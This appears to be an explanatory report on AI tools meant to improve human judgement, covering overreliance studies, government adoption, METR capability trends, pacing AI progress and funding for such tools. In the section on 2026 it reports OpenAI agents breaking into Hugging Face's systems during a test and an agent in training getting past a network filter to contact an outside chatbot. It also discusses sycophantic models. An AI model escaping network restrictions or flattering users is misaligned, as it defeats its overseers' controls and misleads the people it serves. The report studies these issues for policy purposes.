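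In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the comparison group. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that an adviser had been thoroughly tested, which made almost no difference to the comparison group.

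Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. Their study can't establish this, because the cadets also chose a military career, volunteered in return for course credit, and took part three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. Cadets also aren't senior officers, and identifying an aircraft is much simpler than judging a plan for war.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure seems too high. If 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and four of the nine conditions involved AI, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer in such a round would then appear to have rejected the advice.

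Training individuals can't prevent every form of overreliance. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation might instruct staff, through its standard procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A health official could notice that the death rate the AI gives is wrong and still use it, because the ministry requires a written justification whenever staff depart from the AI's figure but not when they agree with it.

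### Why adoption is slow

The American government has been slower than companies to adopt AI. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) blames a shortage of technical staff, complicated purchasing rules, old computer systems, strict security needs, legal requirements and poor incentives. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that adoption had accelerated by April 2026, but a few large agencies still dominated.

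The briefing system the health minister might want is harder to buy than a tool for typing up minutes. To be useful, it needs patient data, cabinet papers and perhaps intelligence reports, which may sit on separate networks under different rules. Someone has to certify that the system won't leak this material. The model the ministry tested may be out of date by the time officials have written a tender, compared bids and completed the security checks.

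Legal accountability is another obstacle, because English courts expect a public body that consults the public to conscientiously consider the responses. If a summary leaves out the caretaker's warning about ventilation, someone could challenge the minister's decision in court, and she would have to explain how she had considered a reply that nobody read. Traceable sources help only if officials have time to check them.

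Forethought also argues that a tool has to benefit the particular person inside the organisation who risks their reputation to introduce it. A senior official who buys a forecasting system gets the blame if it fails. If it succeeds, it may mainly produce evidence that colleagues were wrong. Singapore had a champion at the top of its civil service, but a junior analyst with the same idea would have had much less protection.

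Pilots don't necessarily solve these problems. *Whitehall and AI*, by Aiyar-Majeed and Gill, reports that British officials were running many promising pilots but were held back by poor data infrastructure and a lack of agreement on how to evaluate results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found similar difficulties in moving from pilots to wider use when it reviewed 200 government uses of AI for *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

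Slow adoption protects governments from some mistakes, but Forethought warns it can also lead to a rush later. A government that has spent years avoiding AI may suddenly adopt it in a crisis, with no experienced staff, little time for testing and few suppliers to choose from. Hasty adoption could let whoever controls the systems influence policy unnoticed, and it would make officials more dependent on the companies they are supposed to regulate. Forethought therefore favours measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical experts who can test a system before a ministry depends on it.

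### Has AI improved any government decision?

At least one good example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In summer 2020 Greece reopened its borders to tourists but could test only a fraction of them, so it used an AI system called Eva to choose whom to test. Travellers gave details such as their age, sex and home region before they arrived. Eva used recent test results to estimate infection rates for different groups. It then assigned most tests to groups that seemed to have high rates and some to groups with few recent test results. Without the latter, it could have missed a new outbreak in a group that had previously seemed safe.

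Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. It also did better than rules based on countries' published infection figures, which were often late or unreliable. Officials also used Eva's estimates when deciding which countries' travellers should face stricter entry rules.

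Eva found more infections with the same number of tests, so it did more than speed up paperwork. But the Greek government had already decided to admit tourists and had given the system a measurable goal. Ministers could not have learned from any number of test results how much risk to residents was worth accepting to save hotel workers' jobs. The British trials and the Emirati announcements offer no comparable evidence of improvement on either kind of question.

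Governments could look for such evidence without waiting for the long-term results of their policies. A ministry could randomly give an AI briefing system to half of its policy teams. Experienced officials who didn't know which teams had the system could then review the advice, count the serious options and objections each team had missed, and score the team's forecasts a year later. The teams with the system would also need to write some advice without it, to check whether they had become worse at noticing what it left out.

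## Would wisdom tools arrive in time to guide the AI transition?

A trial of that kind would take more than a year. By the time the results came in, the ministry might be using different AI systems and facing different dangers. During the AI transition, when AI systems take over much of the world's intellectual work, governments and companies may have to make some of their hardest decisions before they have good tools to help them.

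### Why a few months could matter

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that the order in which AI abilities arrive could matter a great deal, because some raise the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, while others, such as forecasting, negotiation and help with moral reflection, could lower it. Companies will probably build most valuable tools eventually, so extra effort is unlikely to bring one forward by decades. Forethought thinks it may speed up tools with an obvious market by only weeks or months, but tools that are less profitable or harder to imagine by many months or even years. When AI is improving fast, that could be enough for a protective ability to arrive before the danger it addresses.

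Suppose AI can help a health minister plan for attacks on hospital computers once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and can carry out such attacks by itself once it can complete tasks that take 80 hours. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the minister has four months to prepare. A planning tool that takes six months to build, test and adopt arrives two months too late. Cutting that to three months would put the tool in use a month before AI could carry out the attacks. But if the process takes 18 months, as it easily could in a government, saving three months still leaves the tool 11 months late.

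People who wait also fall behind the newest systems. If the length of task doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

With d = 4, a six-month lead gives a group AI that can do tasks about 2.8 times as long, and an 18-month delay leaves it behind by a factor of about 23. If the ministry spent 18 months approving an assistant that could do one-hour tasks, criminals using the newest model could by then have one that did 23-hour tasks.

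### How reliable is the doubling time?

The doubling time comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It estimates how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubles every four months. METR's January estimates of the doubling time (METR, 2026) depend on the starting date.

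| Period | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 times | 7 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 times | 18 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.2 times | about 70 times |

The choice of tasks affects these estimates too. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although a systematic error could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a factor of 2.8 doesn't represent a fixed gain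 in ability.

Real work is a harder test than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Benchmark projections were 41 and 33 times as long. A constant gap wouldn't change the doubling time for task length, but Naam argues that the gap is growing.

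Some of the data behind this argument comes from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). In March, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 23 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at a similar success rate therefore at least doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started to delegate easier work. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

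The trend may also change. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably slow that year or the next. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. Naam also cites two economists who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

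A doubling time of four months seems a reasonable assumption for tasks like METR's, but it is less certain for ordinary work. If the doubling time shrank to two months, a six-month lead would amount to a factor of 8.

### Why judgement may lag behind

Developers can improve a model quickly when software can check its answers, because training can then strengthen whatever led to the right ones. A model can work through thousands of mathematics problems in the time a minister takes to hold one meeting, but a decision she makes about schools might not show its full effects until the pupils are adults.

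Mathematics shows how fast progress can be with such checks. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026. In between, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected it after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But faulty problems can't account for most of the rise, because a system that solved all the sound ones would have scored far above 5 per cent.

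In November, *AI #196*, a weekly summary of AI news by the blogger thezvi, reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by reading, and was written in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

The closest measure of judgement comes from METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On designing tests, the best recent models reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. That is hard to reconcile with the finding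 that no design was useful, unless the bar was low. The gain is still much smaller than the one on FrontierMath, as far as a percentage can be compared with a staff judgement.

Reports from AI companies fit this picture only partly. Researchers at OpenAI told the company that its agents lacked research taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. According to Infobae, those working on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all the central ideas. Some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. One had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

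But in OpenAI's data, agents weren't always more successful at work that is easier to check. TechRadar reports that they completed 69 per cent of communication tasks and only 25 per cent of those that involved writing software to run models. Reviewers may have been more lenient about communication, because a badly judged memo is harder to spot than software that doesn't work. Language models may also be better at some kinds of judgement than at some kinds of engineering.

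Forecasting is a partial exception to the lag, since AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-term questions. But nobody can score a long-range forecast until the date it covers, which may come after the decisions it was meant to inform.

### Could wisdom feed on itself?

Leong is more hopeful about timing. Many AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong proposes aiming for a similar growth of wisdom instead. A group of people, or several organisations working together, could do this by using AI advisers to make better decisions, including decisions about how to improve the advisers. Leong thinks this might start with weaker AI than an intelligence explosion needs, and so might come first.

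The proposal depends on wisdom making it easier to gain more wisdom. Leong's reason is that wiser people are better at recognising good advice and noticing which assumptions to question. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first round of advice improves a group's judgement by one unit, and each later round adds a share r of what the previous round added. If r is 0.5, the total approaches

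1 / (1 − r) = 2 units

and never passes it. Growth continues without limit only if r is at least 1, and nobody has measured r. The loop could also run backwards, because people who prefer flattery may choose a worse adviser each time. Even with a high r, each round could take years if the group has to wait to find out whose advice was good. AI research can use quicker tests.

Leong supports the claim about weaker AI by pointing out that the wisest people don't all have exceptional intellects. But they all have human general intelligence, so the comparison is weak evidence of how little intelligence a machine could need. Leong concedes that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, made the claim less likely because it suggested that thinking longer when answering would matter more. A better argument might be that one short instruction made existing agents much more willing to admit uncertainty,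 which suggests that some improvements don't need a stronger model.

Another premise is that reckless people would benefit less from wisdom tools. Leong expects them to care less about wisdom and to ask for the wrong things, and thinks a wise adviser might make them realise their foolishness if they did acquire one. This argument is strongest for tools that cover all of wisdom, including judging which goals are worth pursuing. But someone who wants only forecasting and planning, which are the easiest parts to build, can leave out the rest.

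Leong also expects work on wisdom to do less to advance AI capabilities in general. This seems the weakest premise. If AI agents lack the judgement to choose good research questions, this is slowing the automation of AI research. An adviser with excellent judgement could remove that obstacle and speed up the intelligence explosion it was meant to precede. In a later comment in *If this timeline is correct, what do you think people should do?*, Leong worries that most wisdom capabilities "might be acceleratory", but wonders whether this matters if AI is already improving itself.

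The term "explosion" is therefore too strong for the argument. A slower version could still be valuable. Several organisations might use existing tools to avoid a few serious mistakes, and the time and trust they saved could help them avoid the next ones.

### What the tools could have done in 2026

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside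 chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause.

Before restarting in August, the company could have asked a forecasting system how likely it was that an agent would get around its network restrictions within 30 days. That question has a clear answer, and AI forecasters were already good at predicting events over such periods. The forecaster would have needed confidential details about the new safeguards, so it would probably have had to run inside the company. A briefing system could have listed the conditions for restarting and the evidence missing for each. Neither tool could have decided how much risk to the public was acceptable. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) said that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

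Anthropic had promised additional security and monitoring by the time its AI sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. After METR's investigation, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already passed that point (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The public can't settle this while the main evidence is secret. Forethought suggests that trusted AI inspectors could examine confidential material without leaking it. An inspector that both sides trusted could read the unredacted report and publish only its estimate of the speed-up.

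Company leaders also called for a slower pace. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that by December Amodei had written a second part about legislation and OpenAI had suggested tracking progress by perplexity.

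Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower numbers are better. Companies can calculate perplexity easily, and it may be a good early sign of growing power. But it is almost no guide to whether the model gives good advice or whether anyone uses that advice well. If the aim of pacing is to let judgement catch up, governments would also need to track something like METR's judgement tasks.

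### Would slowing AI buy enough time?

Slowing AI helps because much of the work of introducing a tool takes just as long however fast AI improves. Officials have to run trials, learn to use the tool and find out when to distrust it. In the hospital example, the tool becomes possible one doubling in task length before the danger does. If officials need 18 months to adopt the tool, it will be in use before the danger arrives only if each doubling takes more than 18 months instead of four, and no company has offered to slow down that much. If a doubling took eight months and officials needed only six, the tool would be in use two months before the danger arrived.

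By the same calculation, a two-week pause leaves the tool thirteen and a half months late. Such pauses can still be worthwhile for fixing a particular safeguard, which is why OpenAI said it needed them, but they are too short for ministries to learn anything. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks after announcing its September pause.

Arranging a long slowdown is also harder than building a tool. Forethought points out that people can often speed up a helpful application on their own, whereas delaying a harmful one may require consensus. A company that stops alone may lose its lead to a competitor. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to test and introduce the tools, and that work will cost money even if everyone agrees to wait.

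Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that trustworthy AI advisers might help bring about a slowdown, but worries that they may take too much longer to build than systems that are merely smarter. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* develops this idea, proposing that advisers with a good record in policy analysis would warn that an intelligence explosion was dangerous, and people could coordinate around the warning. The advisers would only need to be good and trusted enough to win time for better ones, not to solve every problem of the transition.

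Many people were already giving warnings in 2026, however, including those running the AI companies. AI advisers would have to add something to those warnings. Rival companies and governments might believe a neutral system's estimate when they wouldn't believe a competitor's, and a negotiation tool might find terms for slowing down that they could all accept. But that kind of trust depends on a track record, which takes time to build.

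### What late tools could still improve

Many decisions will remain open after the first dangerous systems arrive. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Clarifying 'wisdom'*, considers a rule that AI systems should become wiser before doing anything irreversible in highly unfamiliar domains. The rule is meant for systems that already try to do what people want, since even they could make a catastrophic mistake about a question nobody has faced before. By late 2026, people were openly debating whether to hand control of the future to AI at all. A tool that came too late to prevent the attacks on the hospitals could still help people decide that question, or decide whether some software deserves legal rights.

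A wisdom tool that arrives late can do more if people have kept their decisions reversible. If a minister lets an AI system allocate hospital beds for six months, keeps the staff who used to do it, and sets a date for review, a better AI adviser in two years can help her change course. If she has dismissed the staff and signed a twenty-year contract, the adviser may only be able to explain the mistake. Forethought warns that tools for making binding commitments could lock in such choices before people are wise enough to make them. Ministers and companies can put review dates and exit clauses into their contracts now.

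## Can wisdom tools be given priority on purpose?

A minister can switch to a better adviser in two years only if somebody builds one. Companies make most AI products, and they make what customers will pay for. Wisdom tools sell badly, partly for reasons that would remain even if every developer meant well.

### Who pays for better judgement

Part of a wisdom tool's benefit goes to people who never bought it. Suppose a parent could pay £6 a month for software that warns her when a claim about school closures is unreliable. The warnings are worth £2 a month to her. They also stop her passing false claims on to fifty neighbours, which is worth 20p a month to each of them, or £10 in total. The software does £12 worth of good for £6, but she won't buy it, and the company can't charge her neighbours. Governments subsidise vaccination for much the same reason.

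Buyers also have to recognise good advice. A minister finds out within a week whether a one-week forecast was right, but she may never learn that her briefing left out the one important reply. She can tell immediately whether a conversation was pleasant. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was colder, and within days the company brought the old one back for paying customers. Some users may have missed GPT-4o's writing style more than its flattery, but the episode shows that subscribers can make a company keep a personality they like.

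How a company charges affects what it wants from its users. A subscriber pays the same each month however much she asks, and the company pays for the computation behind every answer, so it has no direct reason to keep her talking. But it needs her to keep subscribing, and she may decide whether to do so by how the conversations feel. Advertising earns more the longer people stay, and it gives the company a reason to steer questions towards purchases. A parent who asks why her son is afraid to go back to school may need to ring his teacher, which no advertiser pays to promote. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they wouldn't influence its answers, while Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of them.

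Under an automation contract, a business pays an AI company for work such as answering customers or writing software. These contracts reward accuracy more directly because the business can check much of the work. But the business usually wants to use less human labour, so it has little reason to pay extra for a system that teaches its staff to judge better.

### What people ask AI for

The case for leaving wisdom tools to the market starts with what people already do. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used software to classify messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the study's breakdown by purpose:

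| What the user wanted | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Information or advice ("asking") | 49% |
| A piece of text or a finished task ("doing") | 40% |
| To share views or feelings ("expressing") | 11% |

Only 4.2 per cent of messages were about programming. According to passages quoted by National Review, asking was growing faster than doing, and it scored higher both in users' own feedback and in an automatic measure of satisfaction. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is valuable largely because it helps people make decisions, especially in jobs that depend on knowledge.

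So people want advice, and some will pay for it. But "asking" covers both how to boil an egg and whether to close a school, and flattery can also raise satisfaction. The sample also leaves out business subscriptions, through which companies buy automation.

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, distinguishes errors the market will correct from those it won't in its *Request for Proposals* for projects on AI forecasting and sound reasoning. AI companies have good reason to eliminate invented court cases, because customers notice them. But Coefficient Giving expects many subtler errors and biases to survive because they don't hurt sales. A minister, for example, probably won't know to change supplier if her AI assistant slightly favours whichever option she mentions first.

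Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $8–10 million on the call. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest more than $300 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres. At that rate, they would spend $10 million about every 18 minutes. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because wisdom tools run in the same data centres and AI companies pay for some of the relevant research themselves. Even a hundred times as much grant money would be about a third of one per cent of the companies' planned investment.

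### Four ways to speed up a chosen tool

A small budget can still matter if it pays for something that others then use. Forethought lists four ways to bring forward a particular application of AI.

One way to give wisdom tools priority is to supply data and tests. Developers who want an assistant that prevents serious mistakes need examples of mistakes, so a health ministry could collect 500 old briefings and have experienced officials mark what each one got wrong. Tests help because developers compete to score well on them and can sometimes use them to train models automatically. Forethought suggests benchmarks for negotiation tools, and thinks a prize for better benchmarks may achieve more than collecting data directly.

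Coefficient Giving describes a test that would suit an AI adviser to ministers. The tester asks a model to justify an answer, changes the factor it cited, and asks the original question again. If a model advises keeping the schools closed because of poor ventilation, but gives the same advice about schools with excellent ventilation, ventilation probably wasn't the reason. Another test would measure how much better informed people are after talking to a model. Coefficient Giving wanted the results published on websites and updated for each new model, so that companies would compete to get better results.

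The second lever is scaffolding, meaning software built around an existing model. The best forecasting systems work this way. A stronger model may make the scaffolding unnecessary within a year, but Forethought thinks it can still be worth building if that year is critical, or if the system produces data that helps train the next one.

The third is to influence who gets computing power. As AI systems take over more research, progress in a field will depend increasingly on how many of them work on it and for how long. A company with 10,000 research agents could assign 500 of them to forecasting and negotiation, or a government could reserve part of a national computing centre for the same work. Few outsiders can influence these decisions, because they would have to persuade the people who control the machines.

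The last lever is to remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI. A tool may need a simpler interface, a trusted name, or privacy protection good enough for patient records. This looks especially important for governments, where purchasing rules and security checks already delay tools that work.

### A barrier removed on X

X lowered one such obstacle in July 2025, when it began accepting AI-written Community Notes. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young describes building the system that wrote the first one to appear, and says that people saw the system's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

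They got there partly through volume. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* gives an earlier count, in which 174 of the leading AI writer's 1,143 notes were rated helpful, or about 15 per cent. The leading human had 105 out of 443, or about 24 per cent. The two may have chosen posts of different difficulty, so this doesn't prove that the human wrote better notes. But 969 of the AI's notes hadn't been rated helpful, and volunteers spent time on each one they read. Faster writing could therefore make rating the bottleneck.

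The same AI writer also produced a note with a false claim about a "No Kings" protest. A screenshot of the note spread before volunteers had finished rating it, according to an editor quoted in Columbia Journalism Review who works at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Requiring agreement between opponents doesn't help if people share a note before the rating is finished. X publishes the data, so outsiders can at least study such problems. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* draws on seven months of that data.

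### Should 30 per cent of the field work on this?

Forethought suggests that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up helpful AI applications now, and that more than half could easily be doing so once the applications become important. These applications include much more than wisdom tools, such as automated AI safety research, stronger computer security and monitoring systems for new viruses.

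Forethought gives reasons for the suggestion but no calculation. Someone who helps automate a kind of work may direct AI systems that do far more of it than she could. Few people had entered the area when Forethought wrote in March 2025, and early entrants gain experience that others lack. Many people can also build different tools at the same time, whereas people who work on policy often compete to influence the same few decisions.

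These are good reasons for some people to move, but they support moving 10 per cent about as well as 30. The right share depends on how quickly the returns fall. If a field has 1,000 people and the first 50 take the best projects, the next 250 may add little, and some would be giving up work they do better. Forethought also expects AI to make some of today's work obsolete and advises leaving such work until it takes little effort. Moving 300 people now could still make sense, but they should do work that a new model wouldn't make worthless, such as collecting data and winning over institutions.

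### Fellowships and grants

In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps start new organisations, tried to bring people into the field with a twelve-week fellowship. Its announcement, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, offered fellows $25,000 to $50,000, a shared office near San Francisco and advice from experts. From 14 July to 3 October, fellows would explore possible tools, write plans, build prototypes and present them to funders, including FLF, which hoped some projects would grow into organisations.

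According to a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, people are still developing several of the 2025 projects after the summer, in several cases with FLF's support, but the organisers haven't decided whether to run more fellowships. Survival is a weak measure of success, since a project can last for years on grants without improving anyone's decisions. FLF could learn more from a randomised trial of one prototype.

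Grant money has been less steady. Coefficient Giving expected to give typical projects between $100,000 and $1 million, and at that grant size it could have funded between eight and a hundred. It accepted proposals until 6 February 2026. Less than three weeks later, it announced that it was closing its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund stopped operating on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving says it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds.

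Other money remains available. In March, CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the University of Washington, advertised Coefficient Giving's support for courses, fellowships and events, and listed "AI for epistemics" (AI that helps people form accurate beliefs) among the funder's interests. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* includes forecasting among the supporting fields that the new fund will back. But a young field whose main funder changes direction within weeks faces the same danger as Engelbart's laboratory, which depended heavily on one sponsor.

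Some critics would welcome the cuts. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* was written by a forecaster who ranked eighth on one platform and won a five-figure sum on prediction markets, so the author had something to gain from forecasting's prestige. The author objects that supporters start with forecasts and look for decisions they could inform, when they should start with a problem and look for what would solve it. The author guesses that funders have spent about $100 million on forecasting. Defenders compare forecasting research to public statistics, which help many people a little in ways that are hard to trace.

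That defence may be right, but it would excuse almost any project that had no visible effect. The criticism also applies to the American intelligence agencies, which paid for accurate forecasts but left them out of the reports that leaders read. It applies much less to a tool that somebody asked for. A funder could require each applicant to name an official who has agreed to use the tool for a particular decision. Coefficient Giving counted evidence of demand from decision-makers in an applicant's favour but didn't require it.

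### What AI companies promise in writing

AI companies can give wisdom priority without grants by changing how they train their general assistants. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which guides the model's training, describes the character and conduct the company wants. It says Claude should not flatter people or encourage more use or reliance than they would endorse on reflection. A person who asks for code may not want a lesson, but Claude should help her learn if she has said she wants to learn programming. The constitution also says Claude should encourage independent thinking and help people see more wisely by their own standards.

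OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to express uncertainty, to avoid sycophancy, and not to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own. In a separate post in August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT should help users think through a question such as whether to leave a partner, rather than simply answer it. It also said that it didn't measure success by how much time people spent using ChatGPT.

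These come close to describing a wisdom tool. But the companies wrote these promises themselves and can change them, and the promises let businesses adapt the models within limits. A ministry could probably instruct its assistant to write short summaries and leave out its doubts unless asked.

Evidence of compliance is patchy and comes mostly from the companies. OpenAI broke its rule against sycophancy with the update it withdrew in 2025. Anthropic studied requests for personal guidance in a sample of about 639,000 conversations, each with a different user, from March and April 2026, soon after it published the constitution. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company says it used software to check whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Claude usually did, though less reliably when people asked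 about relationships or spirituality.

Sycophancy on relationship questions fell by half in Claude Opus 4.7 after Anthropic looked for breaches of the written rule and trained against them, which suggests that the rule had some effect. But Anthropic checked only what Claude said, which can't show whether people came to think more independently. That promise is more ambitious and brings less commercial reward.

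### Would the tools come anyway?

If accurate advice sells, grants may only pay for tools that companies would soon have built. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers this objection. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, or they may withdraw when a funder arrives. If a funder spends $1 million on a fact-checking tool and a company then cancels $800,000 of similar work, the grant has added only $200,000 of work overall. AI may also soon make the tool cheap to copy.

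Forethought replies that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that even a brief head start is valuable if it comes at a crucial time. Funders can choose tools with few paying customers, or work that AI will be slow to take over, such as trials with human participants. They can also build one convincing example for companies to copy, and count it as a success if those companies overtake them.

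The objection holds for some tools but not others. Hedge funds already buy AI forecasts, and a cheaply built bot has won a major contest, so another general forecasting system seems a poor use of charitable money. Forecasts about a regional epidemic, designed with the officials who will use them, have fewer buyers. Public tests of whether assistants weaken their users' judgement have fewer still, because a company that pays for such a test may get bad publicity from the results.

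### Does this work speed up AI itself?

People who think AI is already advancing too fast may object to any project that makes it more useful. Forethought separates tools by how close they are to AI research. A negotiation tool could affect the pace of AI only indirectly. It could speed up AI by attracting investors, or slow it by drawing talented people away from building more powerful models. Tools that automate research in one field could help automate it in others, and Forethought counts any resulting speed-up in AI as a drawback.

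Suppose a grant makes a good negotiation tool available 180 days sooner but also brings dangerous AI forward by one day. The grant is worthwhile unless delaying dangerous AI by a day is worth more than 180 times as much as having the tool a day earlier. That seems a good trade for a tool that might help companies agree to slow down. A grant that makes a training set for teaching models to choose better research questions available 180 days sooner might bring dangerous AI forward by a month. That grant would be a mistake if a day's delay were worth more than about six times as much as having the training set a day earlier.

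Coefficient Giving gives other reasons to expect its grants to have a positive net effect. The sums were modest, the projects would apply models to particular tasks instead of improving the models themselves, and it framed the call to avoid rewarding deception or independent action by AI. The argument from modest sums would weaken if the field grew as Forethought wants. The choice of tasks would matter at any size, so funders who worry about acceleration should prefer tests, interfaces and trials with users to methods that improve models' general reasoning.

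### Whose wisdom would funders choose?

A small group of funders would also decide what counts as good judgement. Several of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and they share a strong interest in existential risk. Coefficient Giving told applicants that it cared mainly about high-stakes decisions, especially about global catastrophes. A tool to help a family decide who should care for a grandmother would probably have scored badly, though many more people face that kind of decision.

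Forethought argues that speeding up good tools is more cooperative than holding back bad ones, since nearly everyone will support the former even if their priorities differ. This is too optimistic about tools that judge people. A politician with a poor record won't welcome software that displays it, and his supporters may call the software biased. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that even if such tools were perfectly fair, half the public would think they favoured the left and the other half the right. The reader proposed building a separate language model whose training data anyone could inspect. That would help critics look for bias, but they might still disagree about which texts a balanced set would contain.

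Funders can reduce the problem by paying for skills that serve many different ends. Good calibration, for example, helps a minister who wants the schools open as much as one who wants them closed. But someone still has to pick the questions that test calibration, and a test with forty questions about vaccines and none about police violence would reflect its author's interests. Two opposing groups could each write half of a test, and a funder could publish every model's score on both halves so that readers could easily spot models that did well only on one side's questions.

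Anthropic and OpenAI already decide how their assistants should advise hundreds of millions of people, and they have far more money than any of these funders, so refusing to fund anything wouldn't leave the choice to the public. Grants from churches, trade unions, universities and governments of different kinds would at least add people who could pay for their own tests and disagree with the results.
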